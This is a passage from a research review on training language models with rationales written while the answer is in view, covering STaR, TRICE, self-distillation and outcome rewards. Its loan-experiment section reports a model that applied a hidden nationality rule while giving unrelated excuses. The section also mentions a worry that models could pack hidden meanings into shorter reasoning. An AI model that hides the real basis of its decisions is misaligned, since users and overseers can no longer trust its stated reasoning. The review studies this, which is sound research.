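Training also differs from use, because the model learns from rationales written with the answer in view but must later write its own without it. *Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning* (2025) treats this mismatch as a trade-off for more efficient sampling. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* that telling a model to conceal the answer made its writing depend on the answer more. Lee and colleagues have since measured the harm in controlled tests.

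In an earlier experiment, reported in *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) trained an eight-billion-parameter model to judge which of two responses people had preferred. When the training rationales came from a model that already knew the preference, the judge did much better on new examples of the same kind than one fine-tuned on filtered rationales written without that knowledge. On a separate benchmark, however, it did worse than before training. Mahan and colleagues suspect that the rationales written with the preference known were too unlike the model's own writing, and that on unfamiliar tasks it therefore fell back on reasoning it had not practised.

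Zelikman and colleagues worried that training on rationales that lead to a dataset's answers will strengthen any prejudice that helps predict those answers, and that hints make this worse by drawing out biased answers the model might not have reached by itself. They also thought it easy to imagine a model that chooses an answer immediately and then writes a rationale to justify it. They took the gain over fine-tuning on answers alone as evidence that rationales improve answers in general, but saw no easy way to tell whether any particular rationale had done so.

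### TRICE: using the hint only as a starting point

Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, looked for a method that trains on the posterior itself. They treat the rationale as a latent variable, which is a quantity that the data leave out. The dataset contains x and y, and the aim is to make y more probable given x, averaged over every rationale the model might write. If the rationale includes the final answer, so that r settles y, the direction in which to change the model's parameters is

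∇ log p(y | x) = Σ_r p(r | x, y) · ∇ log p(r | x)

The symbol ∇ is the change in the parameters that raises a quantity fastest, and the sum runs over all rationales. The equation means that the way to make correct answers more likely is to train on rationales drawn from the posterior. Training on rationales drawn from some other q(r | x, y) generally changes the parameters in a different direction.

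There are far too many possible rationales to add up, so their method, TRICE, keeps a memory with one rationale for each question:

1. Fill the memory with rationales written with the answer in view.
2. For a batch of questions, have the current model write new rationales without the hint.
3. If a new rationale reaches the correct answer, put it in the memory in place of the old one. Otherwise keep the old one.
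4. Train on the rationales in the memory that reach the correct answer, then return to step 2 with another batch.

A hinted rationale stays in memory only until the model succeeds without a hint, which takes five attempts on average if the model solves the question one time in five. This replacement rule is a simple case of Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods for sampling from a distribution that is hard to sample directly. As long as the model changes slowly compared with the rate of replacement, the rationales in memory approximate draws from the posterior. A refined version of TRICE also uses failed attempts to make incorrect rationales less likely.

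Phan and colleagues describe STaR as a biased variant of this procedure that neglects hard questions. Filtering alone weights each question by the model's success rate on it, so a question the model solves 1% of the time counts for a fiftieth as much as one it solves half the time. Hints are meant to fill this gap, but they sometimes fail. In the paper's tests on the 27 reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, STaR finished without a valid rationale for about 8% of the training questions, compared with about 1% for TRICE.

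TRICE was also more accurate than STaR. With Google's PaLM 2-M and no handwritten rationales for the test tasks, TRICE scored 72.8% on BIG-Bench Hard and 74.7% on GSM8K, compared with 62.0% and 53.5% for STaR. Plain answer-blind filtering with four attempts per question scored highest of the three on GSM8K, at 77.9%, but only 64.6% on BIG-Bench Hard. Phan and colleagues left the hint out of TRICE on GSM8K because starting from hinted rationales slowed training and worsened the results.

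These comparisons don't isolate the effect of hints, because STaR also trains for many steps on one fixed set of rationales. Phan and colleagues think the model memorized them, since it could reproduce them almost perfectly by the end. TRICE keeps replacing its rationales, which makes memorization less likely but doesn't guarantee good reasoning. On a question about fruit prices, a model trained with TRICE wrote that apples cost more than plums but less than loquats, which would put apples second. It then gave the correct answer, plums.

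The most direct evidence about how models write rationales when given the answer comes from a method that Phan and colleagues tried and abandoned. They trained a second model, the guide, to do this, hoping it would learn to reason backwards from the answer. In one run, they compared its writing with that of the model that had no hint, using a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, which is zero when they are identical. The difference was about 0.61 units up to the final answer and about 42.5 for the final answer itself. The guide had learned to write what the unhinted model would have written and then insert the correct answer.

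In one example, a man buys a house for $80,000, spends $50,000 on repairs and raises its value by 150%. The guide misread the increase as the new value and calculated a loss of $10,000, but gave the correct answer, $70,000. The unhinted model made the same mistake in nearly the same words and answered −10,000. The guide behaved much like the hinted writer in the worked example, which keeps its old mix of rationales and always ends on the hint.

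### Testing hinted rationales without the hint

A hinted rationale can still be useful if it works for a reader who hasn't seen the answer. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, built this check into training. To discourage shortcuts such as leaking the answer into the trace, they first trained the hinted writer on traces that a model had written without the hint, giving more weight to those that led to correct answers more often. The hinted writer then produced eight new traces for each question. For each trace, the researchers removed the hint, had the original model answer from the trace several times, and computed a weight:

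weight = [p(r | x) / q(r | x, y)]^(1/length) × share of correct answers without the hint

The ratio in brackets is small when the model would be unlikely to write the trace without seeing the answer. Multiplying the plain ratio by the success rate would correct exactly for the difference between q and the posterior. But traces can be thousands of tokens long, which makes the plain ratio extremely variable, so Zhou and colleagues take a root of it that depends on the trace's length. Taking the root makes the weights steadier but introduces some bias.

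In the main experiments, a four-billion-parameter model trained on the highest-weighted trace for each question, together with an existing trace from a stronger model, averaged 55.7% on five mathematics benchmarks. The average was 48.2% when the trace writer had no access to the answer. Giving the writer the answer therefore added more than seven points, in a procedure that favoured traces from which the model could reach the answer without being shown it.

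## What models learn from reasoning written with the answer in view

Zhou and colleagues tested each hinted trace without the hint before training on it, whereas the usual pipeline checks only the final answer. Lee and colleagues measured what a model learns under that weaker check by comparing two ways of prompting for the same traces.

### Two sets of traces for the same problems

The researchers had Qwen3-8B write reasoning traces for mathematics problems under two prompts. One prompt contained only the problem, and the other also gave the correct answer and asked for reasoning that arrives at it. The researchers applied the same correctness filter to both sets of traces and kept the 935 problems for which both prompts had produced a correct trace. They then fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-8B on the traces written without the answer and another on the traces written with it.

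Before this training, the model scored 95.2% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A copy trained on reasoning written without seeing the answer scored 95.1%, while another trained on reasoning written with the answer in view scored 78.9%. That is a drop of about 16 points, even though the original model had already solved all 935 training problems without help.

| Test | Answer-blind copy | Answer-conditioned copy |
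|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 95.4% | 90.5% |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 95.1% | 78.9% |
| Minerva (graduate-level science) | 48.7% | 38.5% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 (olympiad problems) | 71.7% | 44.4% |
| MBPP+ (short programs) | 68.3% | 58.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond (multiple-choice science) | 37.6% | 40.2% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge) | 54.8% | 54.0% |

These are averages over three training runs. The programming row comes from separate copies trained on programming traces, with a reference program as the hint. The two differences on multiple-choice tests are small enough to be due to chance. On MATH-500, the gap was zero for the easiest problems and about 20 points for the two hardest levels.

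The answer-conditioned traces were also shorter, with a median of about 18,200 characters compared with 24,700 for the answer-blind traces. To test whether length explained the harm, the researchers cut each answer-blind trace to the length of its answer-conditioned counterpart and trained another copy of the model on the shortened traces. That copy scored 95.0%, so the shorter length didn't cause the harm.

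Training on hinted traces also lowered scores when a different model had written them. When two models from other families wrote the traces, Qwen3-8B scored 10.2 and 14.8 points lower after training on their hinted traces than on their answer-blind ones. When a much smaller model trained on Qwen3-8B's traces, it scored 6.9 points lower on average with the hinted ones, but the runs ranged from a 16.8-point loss to a slight gain.

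### Stating the answer first

The hinted prompt showed the model the answer and also asked it to argue towards that answer. To separate these two effects, Lee and colleagues kept the answer visible and changed the request. When they told the model to derive the result from scratch and give the answer only at the end, the trained copy scored 90.7%. With two neutral wordings, it scored 93.7% and 94.3%. Seeing the answer therefore lowered the score by a point or two, and the request to argue for it caused most of the drop.

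That request led the model to state the correct answer earlier. In 47.4% of its hinted traces, the answer appeared within the first fifth, compared with 26.6% of its answer-blind traces. The researchers split the hinted traces into 438 that gave the answer early and 497 that didn't, and trained a copy on each group. The copy trained on the early-answer traces scored 64.2%, and the other scored 86.2%. Copies trained on answer-blind traces for the same two groups of problems scored 94.0% and 94.8%, so the choice of problems doesn't explain the difference.

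They then edited each of the 438 early-answer traces to delete the line that first stated the answer, about 1.4% of a typical trace. The copy trained on the edited traces scored 88.8%, which closed 83% of the gap between the copies trained on early-answer and answer-blind traces.

An invented example shows how one line could matter so much. Suppose a model is trained on a problem about how many diagonals a hexagon has, and the reasoning begins "The answer is 9," then explains that each of the six corners has diagonals to three others, so 6 × 3 / 2 = 9. The derivation is good, but the sentence before it teaches the model to name a number before doing any work. Asked about an octagon, the model might begin "The answer is 16" and then write that each of the eight corners has diagonals to four others, since 8 × 4 / 2 = 16. Each corner has diagonals to five others, so the right answer is 20.

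In the early-answer training traces, the answer at the start is always right because it came from the answer key. On a new problem, the model has to guess the early answer. It has learned from hundreds of examples in which the final answer matches the early one, and the text it writes next depends on the guess it has just written.

Lee and colleagues found some of this habit in the trained model's writing. On MATH-500, with no answer in the prompt, the answer-conditioned copy stated its final answer in the first fifth of 48.7% of its traces, compared with 36.5% for the answer-blind copy and 38.7% for the original model. On problems that all three solved, the rate was 45.2% for the answer-conditioned copy and 35.8% for the answer-blind copy. But the answer-conditioned copy wrote more, so a fifth of its trace covered more text. Within a fixed number of characters, the difference on solved problems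 was only 2.3 to 4.4 points.

The answer-conditioned copy ended on a wrong answer in 62 traces, and in 74.2% of them it had stated that answer early. This fits the octagon example, in which the argument follows a bad guess. Hard problems may also account for some of these early answers, since any model may guess early when it can't find a solution.

The answer-conditioned copy also failed to give a usable answer on 7.4% of problems, even with room for about 32,000 tokens, compared with 0.4% for the answer-blind copy. It wrote longer traces than the answer-blind copy, although it had trained on shorter ones. The researchers suggest that it had never learned to search for an unknown answer, and so kept writing without reaching one.

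This is good evidence that the form of a justification can carry over to reasoning about new problems, but much weaker evidence that particular false reasons do. That is because deleting the early answer repaired most of the damage while leaving the arguments in place, including any that the model had distorted to fit the answer key.

### Why STaR's gains need not conflict

Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment on eight models and found that the penalty ranged from 1.2 to 29.8 points. They could largely predict its size before training by measuring how much more often each model stated the answer early when given a hint (the correlation was 0.96). For one model from a new family, they predicted a loss of 17.4 points, and it lost 17.6. Eight is a small sample, though, and the researchers excluded a ninth model because both of its trained copies broke down.

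One of the eight shows how hinted traces can look helpful when the model is compared only with its score before training. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 79.6% on MATH-500 before training and 82.4% after training on hinted traces, but training on answer-blind traces for the same problems brought it to 89.7%, about seven points higher. GPT-J, the model in the STaR experiments, was much weaker, so it had plenty of room to improve and little existing skill that training could damage.

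STaR uses hints only for questions the model failed, which would otherwise have had no rationale. The main experiment here instead compared two traces for each problem. The researchers also ran a closer copy of STaR by adding hinted traces for failed problems to a set of answer-blind ones. For Qwen3-8B, hinted traces made up 45.8% of the combined set, and the score fell from 95.2% to 91.2%. For the weaker DeepSeek model, they made up 27.6%, and the score fell from 92.2% to 90.7%, still far above its starting score. Hinted rationales made up a much smaller share of STaR's final training data on CommonsenseQA.

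The type of task may also matter. GPT-J's rationales for CommonsenseQA's multiple-choice questions were a few sentences long and contained little searching to lose. The lack of a penalty on GPQA-Diamond and MMLU is consistent with this but isn't a direct test, because those copies were trained on mathematics and only tested on multiple-choice questions afterwards. The original Qwen3-8B also scored 41.9% on GPQA-Diamond in that evaluation, compared with 58.1% in Peng and colleagues' evaluation. The first evaluation may have drawn less on the model's reasoning, which would have hidden some of the harm.

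### Telling the writer to hide the answer

If stating the answer early causes the harm, an obvious remedy is to tell the writer to withhold it. Peng and colleagues tested this remedy on general requests from a public chatbot site, where the "answer" is a whole written response. They gave a model the request and the response, had it write a reasoning trace connecting them, and measured in three ways how much the response influenced the trace.

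**Lexical anchoring** is the share of the response's distinctive words that appear in the trace. It excludes words already in the request and gives rare words more weight.

**Trajectory anchoring** measures how much the response helps to predict the trace as the model writes it. Entropy, written H, is a measure of uncertainty, which is high when many next tokens are plausible and zero when only one is possible. With x for the request, y for the response and r for the trace, the score is the average over all positions t of

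H(next token | x, r before t) − H(next token | x, y, r before t)

**Probabilistic anchoring** measures how much the trace helps to predict the response. Let ℓ be the average log-probability of the response's tokens. The score is

[ℓ(y | x, r) − ℓ(y | x)] / [−ℓ(y | x)]

limited to the range from 0 to 1. If the trace removes half of the model's surprise at the response, the score is 0.5. Good reasoning should also make its conclusion easier to predict, so only an unusually high score suggests that the trace has smuggled the response in.

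The researchers put the scores on a common scale by using reference traces, such as reasoning written without seeing the response and plain copies of the response. Lower scores mean less anchoring.

| Instruction to the writer | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Do not reveal the answer until the end | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| Stronger version of the same | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
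| Plan the steps first, without results | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

Telling the model to hide the answer slightly reduced word overlap but increased trajectory anchoring by about a tenth. Peng and colleagues compare this to a psychological effect in which people told not to think of a white bear think of it more, because they have to keep checking for it. To avoid revealing an answer, a model has to take it into account when choosing each word. Text that avoids certain words is also easier to predict for a reader who knows what those words are. The comparison with people is an interpretation, since the measurements show dependence on the answer but not what causes it inside the model.

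The plan in the last row is a list of labelled steps, such as "retrieve" or "infer", each with a short description that leaves out the result. For example, a description may be "calculate the ratio", without the ratio itself. The writer still sees the response but also has the plan to follow.

This does not necessarily contradict the mathematics experiment, in which telling the model to hold the answer back raised the score from 78.9% to 90.7%. That instruction replaced an explicit request to argue for the answer, and it also told the model to derive the result from scratch. The instruction here replaced a neutral request and added only a prohibition. The tasks also differed, since the model in the mathematics experiment had to hide one number and the model here had to hide a whole written response.

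The effect on trained models depended on the task. Peng and colleagues trained models on reasoning traces for 16,000 chatbot requests and tested them on open-ended requests. Models scored 44.0 when the traces were written with the response in view and 45.2 when they were written without it. Planned traces gave 48.2, and also training the trace writer to plan gave 55.1. For this kind of task, writing traces with the answer in view lowered scores only slightly and could raise them.

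Qwen3-8B scored 70.0% on the AIME 2025 mathematics problems before training and 33.3% after training on the neutral traces. The best planned version reached only 44.2%. It is unclear how much of the drop came from writing the traces with the answer in view, because the training data contained little competition mathematics and this test had no answer-blind comparison.

*Beyond the Answer* (2026) describes another approach, which edits the student's own drafts and then uses a fixed model matched to the student to choose between the original and edited versions. The method thus uses the supplied evidence to repair reasoning that the student could plausibly have written.

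### A teacher that has seen the solution

A newer method lets the model write everything itself and uses the solution only for scoring. In distillation, one model, the student, learns to match the probabilities of another, the teacher. In on-policy self-distillation, the student learns from its own text, and the teacher is a copy of the same model with a verified solution in its prompt. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review of the method, describe the process:

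1. The student writes a response to the question, without the solution. The original version stops it at 1,024 tokens.
2. The teacher receives the question, the solution and the student's response. It writes nothing. At each position in the response, it computes a probability for every token that could come next.
3. The program compares these probabilities with the student's own at the same position.
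4. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

Let s be the solution and v a possible next token at position n. The gap between teacher and student at that position is

D_n = Σ_v p(v | x, s, r before n) · log [p(v | x, s, r before n) / p(v | x, r before n)]

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and the gap is zero when the solution doesn't change the probabilities for the next token. Training reduces the average gap over the response. If the solution makes a token more probable, the student becomes more likely to write that token at that position.

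This method gives the student guidance at every token, unlike an outcome reward. It also needs much less generated text. Robert and Qader report using one short response per question, compared with eight of up to 16,000 tokens each in a standard outcome-reward setup, although each of their training steps takes about twice as long.

Like a hinted trace, the guidance depends on information that the student won't have later. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *DemoPSD*, express the problem as a positive quantity of information:

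I(next token; s | x, r before n) > 0

The solution contains information about the next token that the question and the text so far do not. The student doesn't see the solution, so it can't match the teacher exactly. It may instead learn shortcuts that link each training question to its solution but don't help with new questions. Accuracy often rises early in training and then declines. The proposed remedy is for the student to follow the teacher less closely wherever their probabilities differ sharply.

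### Fewer expressions of doubt

Reasoning models often write "wait" or "maybe" and then change course. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) counted how often ten such words appeared in responses to 100 problems that their model solved only occasionally. They varied how much of a correct solution the model could see.

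| In the prompt | Correct | Average length | Words of doubt per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 30% | 13,054 tokens | 182.5 |
| Question and final write-up of a solution | 78% | 12,036 tokens | 159.8 |
| Question and full solution, including its reasoning | 98% | 1,873 tokens | 8.8 |

The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct responses written without a solution, and separately on 800 written with the full solution in view. Its score on AIME 2024 fell from 54.8% to 51.0% after the first kind of training and to 20.2% after the second. This agrees with the experiment on 935 problems, but here the responses written with the solution in view were about a sixth as long as the others, which may account for some of the larger drop.

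Self-distillation with the full solution in the teacher's prompt had a similar effect, and the same model lost roughly 40% of its accuracy on AIME 2024. To test whether the missing words contributed to the loss, Kim and colleagues trained the model with an outcome reward but penalized the ten words, even in correct responses. Its responses became shorter and its accuracy fell, although by less than under self-distillation. Discouraging expressions of doubt therefore seems to cause part of the loss in accuracy.

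*Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues, 2026) examined forks, the points where a response could plausibly go several ways, defined as positions where no next token had a probability of 25% or more. For one reasoning model, putting the solution in the prompt reduced the median share of positions that were forks from about 8.3% to 3.5%. Where the student reconsidered its work, a teacher with the solution discouraged words such as "wait", which a teacher without it supported. The trained students later wrote fewer of these words, even allowing for their shorter responses.

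All five reasoning models in the study lost accuracy on competition mathematics. The smallest, Qwen3-1.7B, fell from 37.2% to 30.8%, while OLMo-7B-Think lost less than a point. To isolate the solution's effect, the researchers had the larger Qwen3-8B teach Qwen3-1.7B with and without it. The student's score rose to 39.2% when the teacher did not have the solution and fell to 35.0% when it did.

The teacher had the solution in its prompt, and its responses were short and usually correct. The student learned to write short responses without having the solution that made them possible. The trained models often matched or beat the originals under a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens. They did worse than the originals when both had room for more than 30,000 tokens, which the originals could use to find and fix mistakes.

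A shorter, more confident style works well on some tasks. On a set of chemistry questions, self-distillation improved accuracy and made responses shorter. Kim and colleagues point out that the set has only six types of question, and that the test uses the same types. A model that has seen many near-copies of a question has less need to reconsider its method. In their own mathematics runs, self-distillation raised scores quickly with up to 128 training problems, but with 512 it fell behind outcome-reward training even on the training problems. On unfamiliar problems, it did worse than outcome-reward training at every training-set size.

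The damage can also build on itself. In some versions of self-distillation, the teacher's parameters gradually follow the student's. Kim and colleagues found that even slow updates shortened responses and lowered accuracy more than a fixed teacher did. They attribute this to a feedback loop in which a more confident student becomes a more confident teacher, which then trains an even more confident student. This loop doesn't confirm itself as the belief about the $10 bill does, because anyone with the answer key can see that the model's answers get worse as its confidence rises.

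### What the solution contributes

By autumn 2026, researchers had begun to ask whether students in this method were learning from the solutions at all. Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, first checked that the teacher could use the solutions. On problems that Qwen3-4B had failed in all twelve attempts, seeing the solution raised its success rate on new attempts from 1.1% to 64.2%. But when teachers had to judge whether student reasoning contained an error, with the solution still in view, they detected only 13% to 25.5% of the errors. Self-distillation relies on a skill closer to judging a student's reasoning than to solving a problem with help.

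Qwen3 models can run with thinking mode on, writing a long trace before the response, or with it off. The largest gains in the study came when the teacher had thinking on and the student had it off. Showing the teacher the solution did not cause these gains. After 100 training steps, students whose teachers had seen only the question scored higher than students whose teachers had also seen the solution, by 15.2 points at four billion parameters and 8.6 points at eight billion.

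Qiu and Agarwal call this "reasoning arbitrage", because the student gains from the difference between two modes of the same model. *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* (2026) similarly calls such teachers "thinking switches" in its subtitle.

Solutions can still help if the training discounts the part of the signal that comes only from the solution. After 100 steps with thinking on for both teacher and student, models trained with the standard method scored 1.9 to 3.6 points lower than when they started, while those trained with this discount scored 0.7 to 1.9 points higher.

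In a smaller test, the researchers trained student models directly on verified corrections of the models' own mistakes. The models got better at predicting the text of such corrections, but they didn't reliably get better at recovering from errors.

In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) varied what the teacher saw. In one comparison they gave it only a final answer, either correct or deliberately wrong, and the correct answers had no consistent advantage. Qwen3-1.7B rose from 34.0% on competition mathematics to 39.9% with correct answers, and to 42.2% and 40.8% with two sets of wrong ones. OLMo-3-7B-Think fell from 63.5% to between 56.9% and 58.9% in all three cases.

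Averaged over five models trained on short responses, a full solution raised accuracy by 0.9 points, the solution to an unrelated problem lowered it by 0.7, and a bare answer lowered it by 3.7. Kaur and colleagues had found that bare answers did less harm than full solutions, but they trained on much longer responses. Li and colleagues conclude that the method is sensitive to its settings and not generally reliable. The differences Li and colleagues report are mostly a few points and come largely from single training runs, so the exact order of the conditions means little.

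The result with wrong answers matters more for the loop. If a student learns about as much from a teacher that has seen a wrong answer, it is probably not absorbing reasons for that answer. It is more likely learning a general change in style, such as in length or confidence. Self-distillation can therefore make a model commit to an answer too soon without giving it any particular false belief.

### Hints during reinforcement learning

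Developers also use hints with outcome rewards. If every attempt at a hard problem fails, all the attempts get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. Some methods then show the model part of a solution and let it finish. In *Don't Tell the Answer, Truly Guide the Reasoning During RL Rollouts*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2025) found that this made rewards rise quickly during training, while accuracy on MATH-500 without hints stalled. The model was getting rewards by completing partial solutions it had been given. When they instead gave general advice on strategy and added a rule that reduced the weight of unstable updates, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 42.9% on four mathematics tests, compared with 39.9% for ordinary outcome-reward training.

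Revealing part of a solution can help. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (Phan, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) reports consistent gains from a method that shares STaR's central step of giving the model a hint and deleting it before training. When all attempts at a problem fail, the program reveals a little more of the solution in the next round. It keeps a guided response only if that response earns a higher reward than every unguided attempt in the same round.

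Two features of the method may limit the damage. The model still earns rewards for unguided attempts, and those attempts don't reinforce a habit that works only with a hint. The program also reveals less of the solution as soon as the model succeeds without help.

### Use in current leading models

Published work doesn't establish how much of this applies to the strongest current models. *DemoPSD* lists Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 as users of on-policy distillation, but that term covers any teacher that scores a student's own text, whether or not the teacher saw solutions. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* describes reinforcement learning as an important part of training for frontier models, which is possible with or without hinted traces. Neither statement shows whether Anthropic, OpenAI or Google trains its current models on answer-conditioned traces.

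The experiments used open-weight models, and the largest student had 32 billion parameters. Before training, a developer with a larger model could check for the main warning sign, which is traces that state the answer near the beginning. The developer would have the model write traces for a sample of problems with and without the answer in view, and compare how often this happens in each set.

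## What an outcome reward reinforces in the reasoning

An outcome reward is based only on the final answer, but training with one also changes how likely the model is to write the same rationale again. A short calculation shows by how much.

### The credit a rationale receives

Let r be the rationale, a the answer the model gives after it, and R(a) the reward, which is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for any other. The model's average reward on question x is

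J = Σ_r Σ_a p(r | x) · p(a | x, r) · R(a)

Training moves the parameters in the direction that raises J fastest, ∇J. For any probability p, ∇p equals p · ∇ log p, and the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms. The direction therefore splits into two averages over the responses the model writes:

∇J = average of [R(a) · ∇ log p(r | x)] + average of [R(a) · ∇ log p(a | x, r)]

Researchers call this the policy gradient. Its rationale term makes the model more likely to write whatever came before a correct answer, and its answer term makes the model more likely to give that answer after that rationale. Zelikman and colleagues point out that STaR without hints does roughly the same thing, because discarding a failed attempt amounts to giving it a reward of zero.

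Averaging R(a) over the answers that might follow r gives the rationale's success rate, s(r), which is the chance that the model answers correctly after writing it. Subtracting a constant b from every reward doesn't change the average direction, because the probabilities of all possible rationales always add up to 1:

Σ_r p(r | x) · b · ∇ log p(r | x) = b · ∇ Σ_r p(r | x) = b · ∇1 = 0

If b is the model's average success rate on the question, s̄, what remains is the rationale's expected credit:

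credit of r = s(r) − s̄

Like STaR's answer-blind filter, an outcome reward therefore favours rationales that make the correct answer more likely than the model's average rationale does. Most methods estimate this advantage by grading a group of sampled answers. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) computes it more directly. The method places the correct answer after each rationale, takes the probability the model gives that answer, and subtracts the average for the other rationales in the group.

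### Sound, empty and false reasons

In the worked example from the STaR section, a tenth of the rationales are derivations, which succeed 90% of the time, and the rest are empty and succeed 20% of the time. The average success rate is 0.27, so a derivation gets 0.90 − 0.27 = +0.63 and an empty rationale gets 0.20 − 0.27 = −0.07. The penalty is small because empty rationales are so common that the average is close to their own success rate.

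An outcome reward can favor some rationales over others only to the extent that the model's answers depend on them. If the answers did not depend on the rationales, the model would succeed equally often after both kinds of rationale, and both would get zero credit on average.

Even then, it selects for success and not for truth. Suppose the questions ask which of five animals lives longest. A derivation compares the animals' usual lifespans. Another rationale starts from the premise that the largest animal always lives longest, which is false, since giant tortoises outlive elephants. But if few of the questions include such a case, this rationale might also be right 90% of the time. Suppose each makes up 5% of what the model writes:

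| Rationale | Share | Success rate | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivation | 5% | 90% | +0.63 |
| False premise | 5% | 90% | +0.63 |
| Empty | 90% | 20% | −0.07 |

The false premise earns exactly as much as the derivation, and it will keep doing so until the training questions include enough tortoises.

An outcome reward selects reasons through their effect on the answer, but rationalization trains the model on reasons whether or not they affect the answer, because its filter passes nearly every hinted rationale. An outcome reward reinforces the premise about large animals only because that premise usually leads to the correct answer. In a hinted rationale, a premise that usually leads to a wrong answer could enter the training data just as easily.

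The answer term also differs. With an outcome reward, its average for a given rationale is s(r) · ∇ log p(y | x, r), where y is the correct answer, so a rationale that rarely leads to y has little influence. Fine-tuning on a hinted trace gives the same gradient full weight. Zhou, Liu and colleagues illustrate the danger with a trace that counts seven apples when the correct answer is six. Training the model to write "6" after that trace teaches it to disregard its own reasoning.

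### How useless text survives

On average, an outcome reward neither reinforces nor penalizes a rationale that has no effect on the answer. Such a rationale can still persist, or even become more common, for several reasons.

Each training update uses a small sample of responses, so chance affects which rationales it reinforces. In a group of sixteen responses from the two-rationale example, about fourteen have empty rationales, and about three of those are correct by chance. Each lucky guess earns the same reward as a correct derivation. In 18% of such groups there are no derivations, so the update only favours empty rationales that happened to come with a correct answer over those that didn't. These chance effects average out over a long enough run, but a real run may stop before they do.

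The standard methods also give every token in a response the same credit. When a useful calculation leads to a reward, training also reinforces any padding beside it. Because the model uses the same parameters to generate its reasoning for every question, a habit that helps on hard questions can also appear on easy ones, where it does nothing.

A 2025 post, *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, compares such text to vestigial organs, which remain after they have lost their use. It describes two competing ways the model can learn to get the reward, by writing out the decisive reason or by producing the answer directly from the question. Once the direct route works, writing the reason earns no extra reward, and the mix of reasoning at that point tends to persist. In the two-rationale example, if the model learned to answer correctly 90% of the time even after an empty rationale, a derivation's credit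 would fall from +0.63 to zero. If derivations were still at 10% then, the reward would not raise their share further.

The post also argues that training reinforces text that is merely correlated with reward. For a whole trace on a single question, correlation and effect are mostly the same, because the model computes the answer from only the question and the trace. A trace with a higher success rate therefore makes the correct answer more likely. But individual sentences within a trace, and habits that spread from one question to another, can be correlated with reward without helping to earn it.

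### The loan experiment

The post's main example comes from a preliminary study, *Do models say what they learn?* (2025), by Arditi and colleagues. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to assess invented applications for a $5,000 loan. Each application gave the person's age, sex, education, job, nationality, income and expenses. The model had to write its reasoning, then recommend approval or rejection. The reward followed a hidden rule of approving every Canadian and rejecting every American.

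After about 150 training steps, the model had learned the rule and followed it on 99.5% of 2,000 new applications. It never gave nationality as a reason. In one pair of applications identical except for nationality, expenses exceeded income by $1,090. The model called this a minor concern for the Canadian but described a relatively high risk of default for the American.

The credit formula helps explain why the true reason never appeared. Training can strengthen only reasoning that the model sometimes writes, and the model almost never wrote that it was approving someone for being Canadian. Under the other rules the researchers tried, the model cited the relevant attribute in its reasons slightly more often after training if citing it had previously coincided with correct answers, and slightly less often if it had coincided with wrong ones.

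One of the other rules was to approve only people whose expenses exceeded their income. The model learned this rule too, and gave reasonable-sounding arguments for it. It described a surplus of $90 as leaving too little room for more debt, and a deficit of $940 as "not significant". The outcome reward had strengthened justifications for a backward rule, even though the training included no answer-conditioned traces.

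Arditi tested whether the nationality model needed this reasoning by making it recommend immediately, without writing any. It followed the rule 73.6% of the time with the original instructions and 81.3% with instructions that asked only for a recommendation. Guessing would give about 50%, so the model had partly learned to apply the rule directly. *Vestigial reasoning in RL* attributes the remaining drop to the unfamiliar format and concludes that the reasoning is vestigial.

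Another result from the same model casts doubt on that conclusion. Arditi and colleagues took 1,200 responses whose reasoning didn't mention nationality, switched the nationality in the application, and left the reasoning unchanged. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same, so when the application and the reasoning disagreed, the model usually followed the reasoning. When the model could add more reasoning before recommending, 75% stayed the same.

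A reply under the study suggests how these results could fit together. Nationality settles the decision early, and the model writes excuses to match. It then reads the decision back from the excuses because that is easier than searching the prompt for one word. The excuses act as a "reliable cache", or store, for the decision. If so, the justifications do steer the answer, although they add nothing to what nationality had already settled. Because a favourable trace makes approval more likely, the reward strengthens favourable readings of Canadians' finances and unfavourable readings of Americans'.

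Replies to the vestigial-reasoning post raise other objections. One commenter expects a length penalty to remove most useless text, and suspects that the known examples come from unfamiliar inputs or from training that didn't reward outcomes alone. The post's author agrees that a length penalty would probably work, but worries it would encourage the model to pack hidden meanings into fewer words. Another commenter points out that many problems, such as a twenty-line proof, are too hard to solve without written steps. The author replies that a model able to do five steps at a time might still write all twenty. That is possible, but the loan task can't test it because it has a one-word rule.

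### Do outcome rewards favour correct reasoning?

Some researchers draw a much more hopeful conclusion from the same mathematics. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, proved that outcome rewards make correct reasoning more common, given two assumptions. ("Verifiable rewards" are outcome rewards from an automatic check.) They call a trace correct if it is logically accurate and complete. Let q be the share of correct traces, α the chance of a right answer after a correct trace, and β the chance after an incorrect one. They assume that α is greater than β, and that each group of sampled responses is large enough to give stable averages. The expected credit is then

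correct traces: (1 − q)(α − β) / σ
incorrect traces: −q(α − β) / σ

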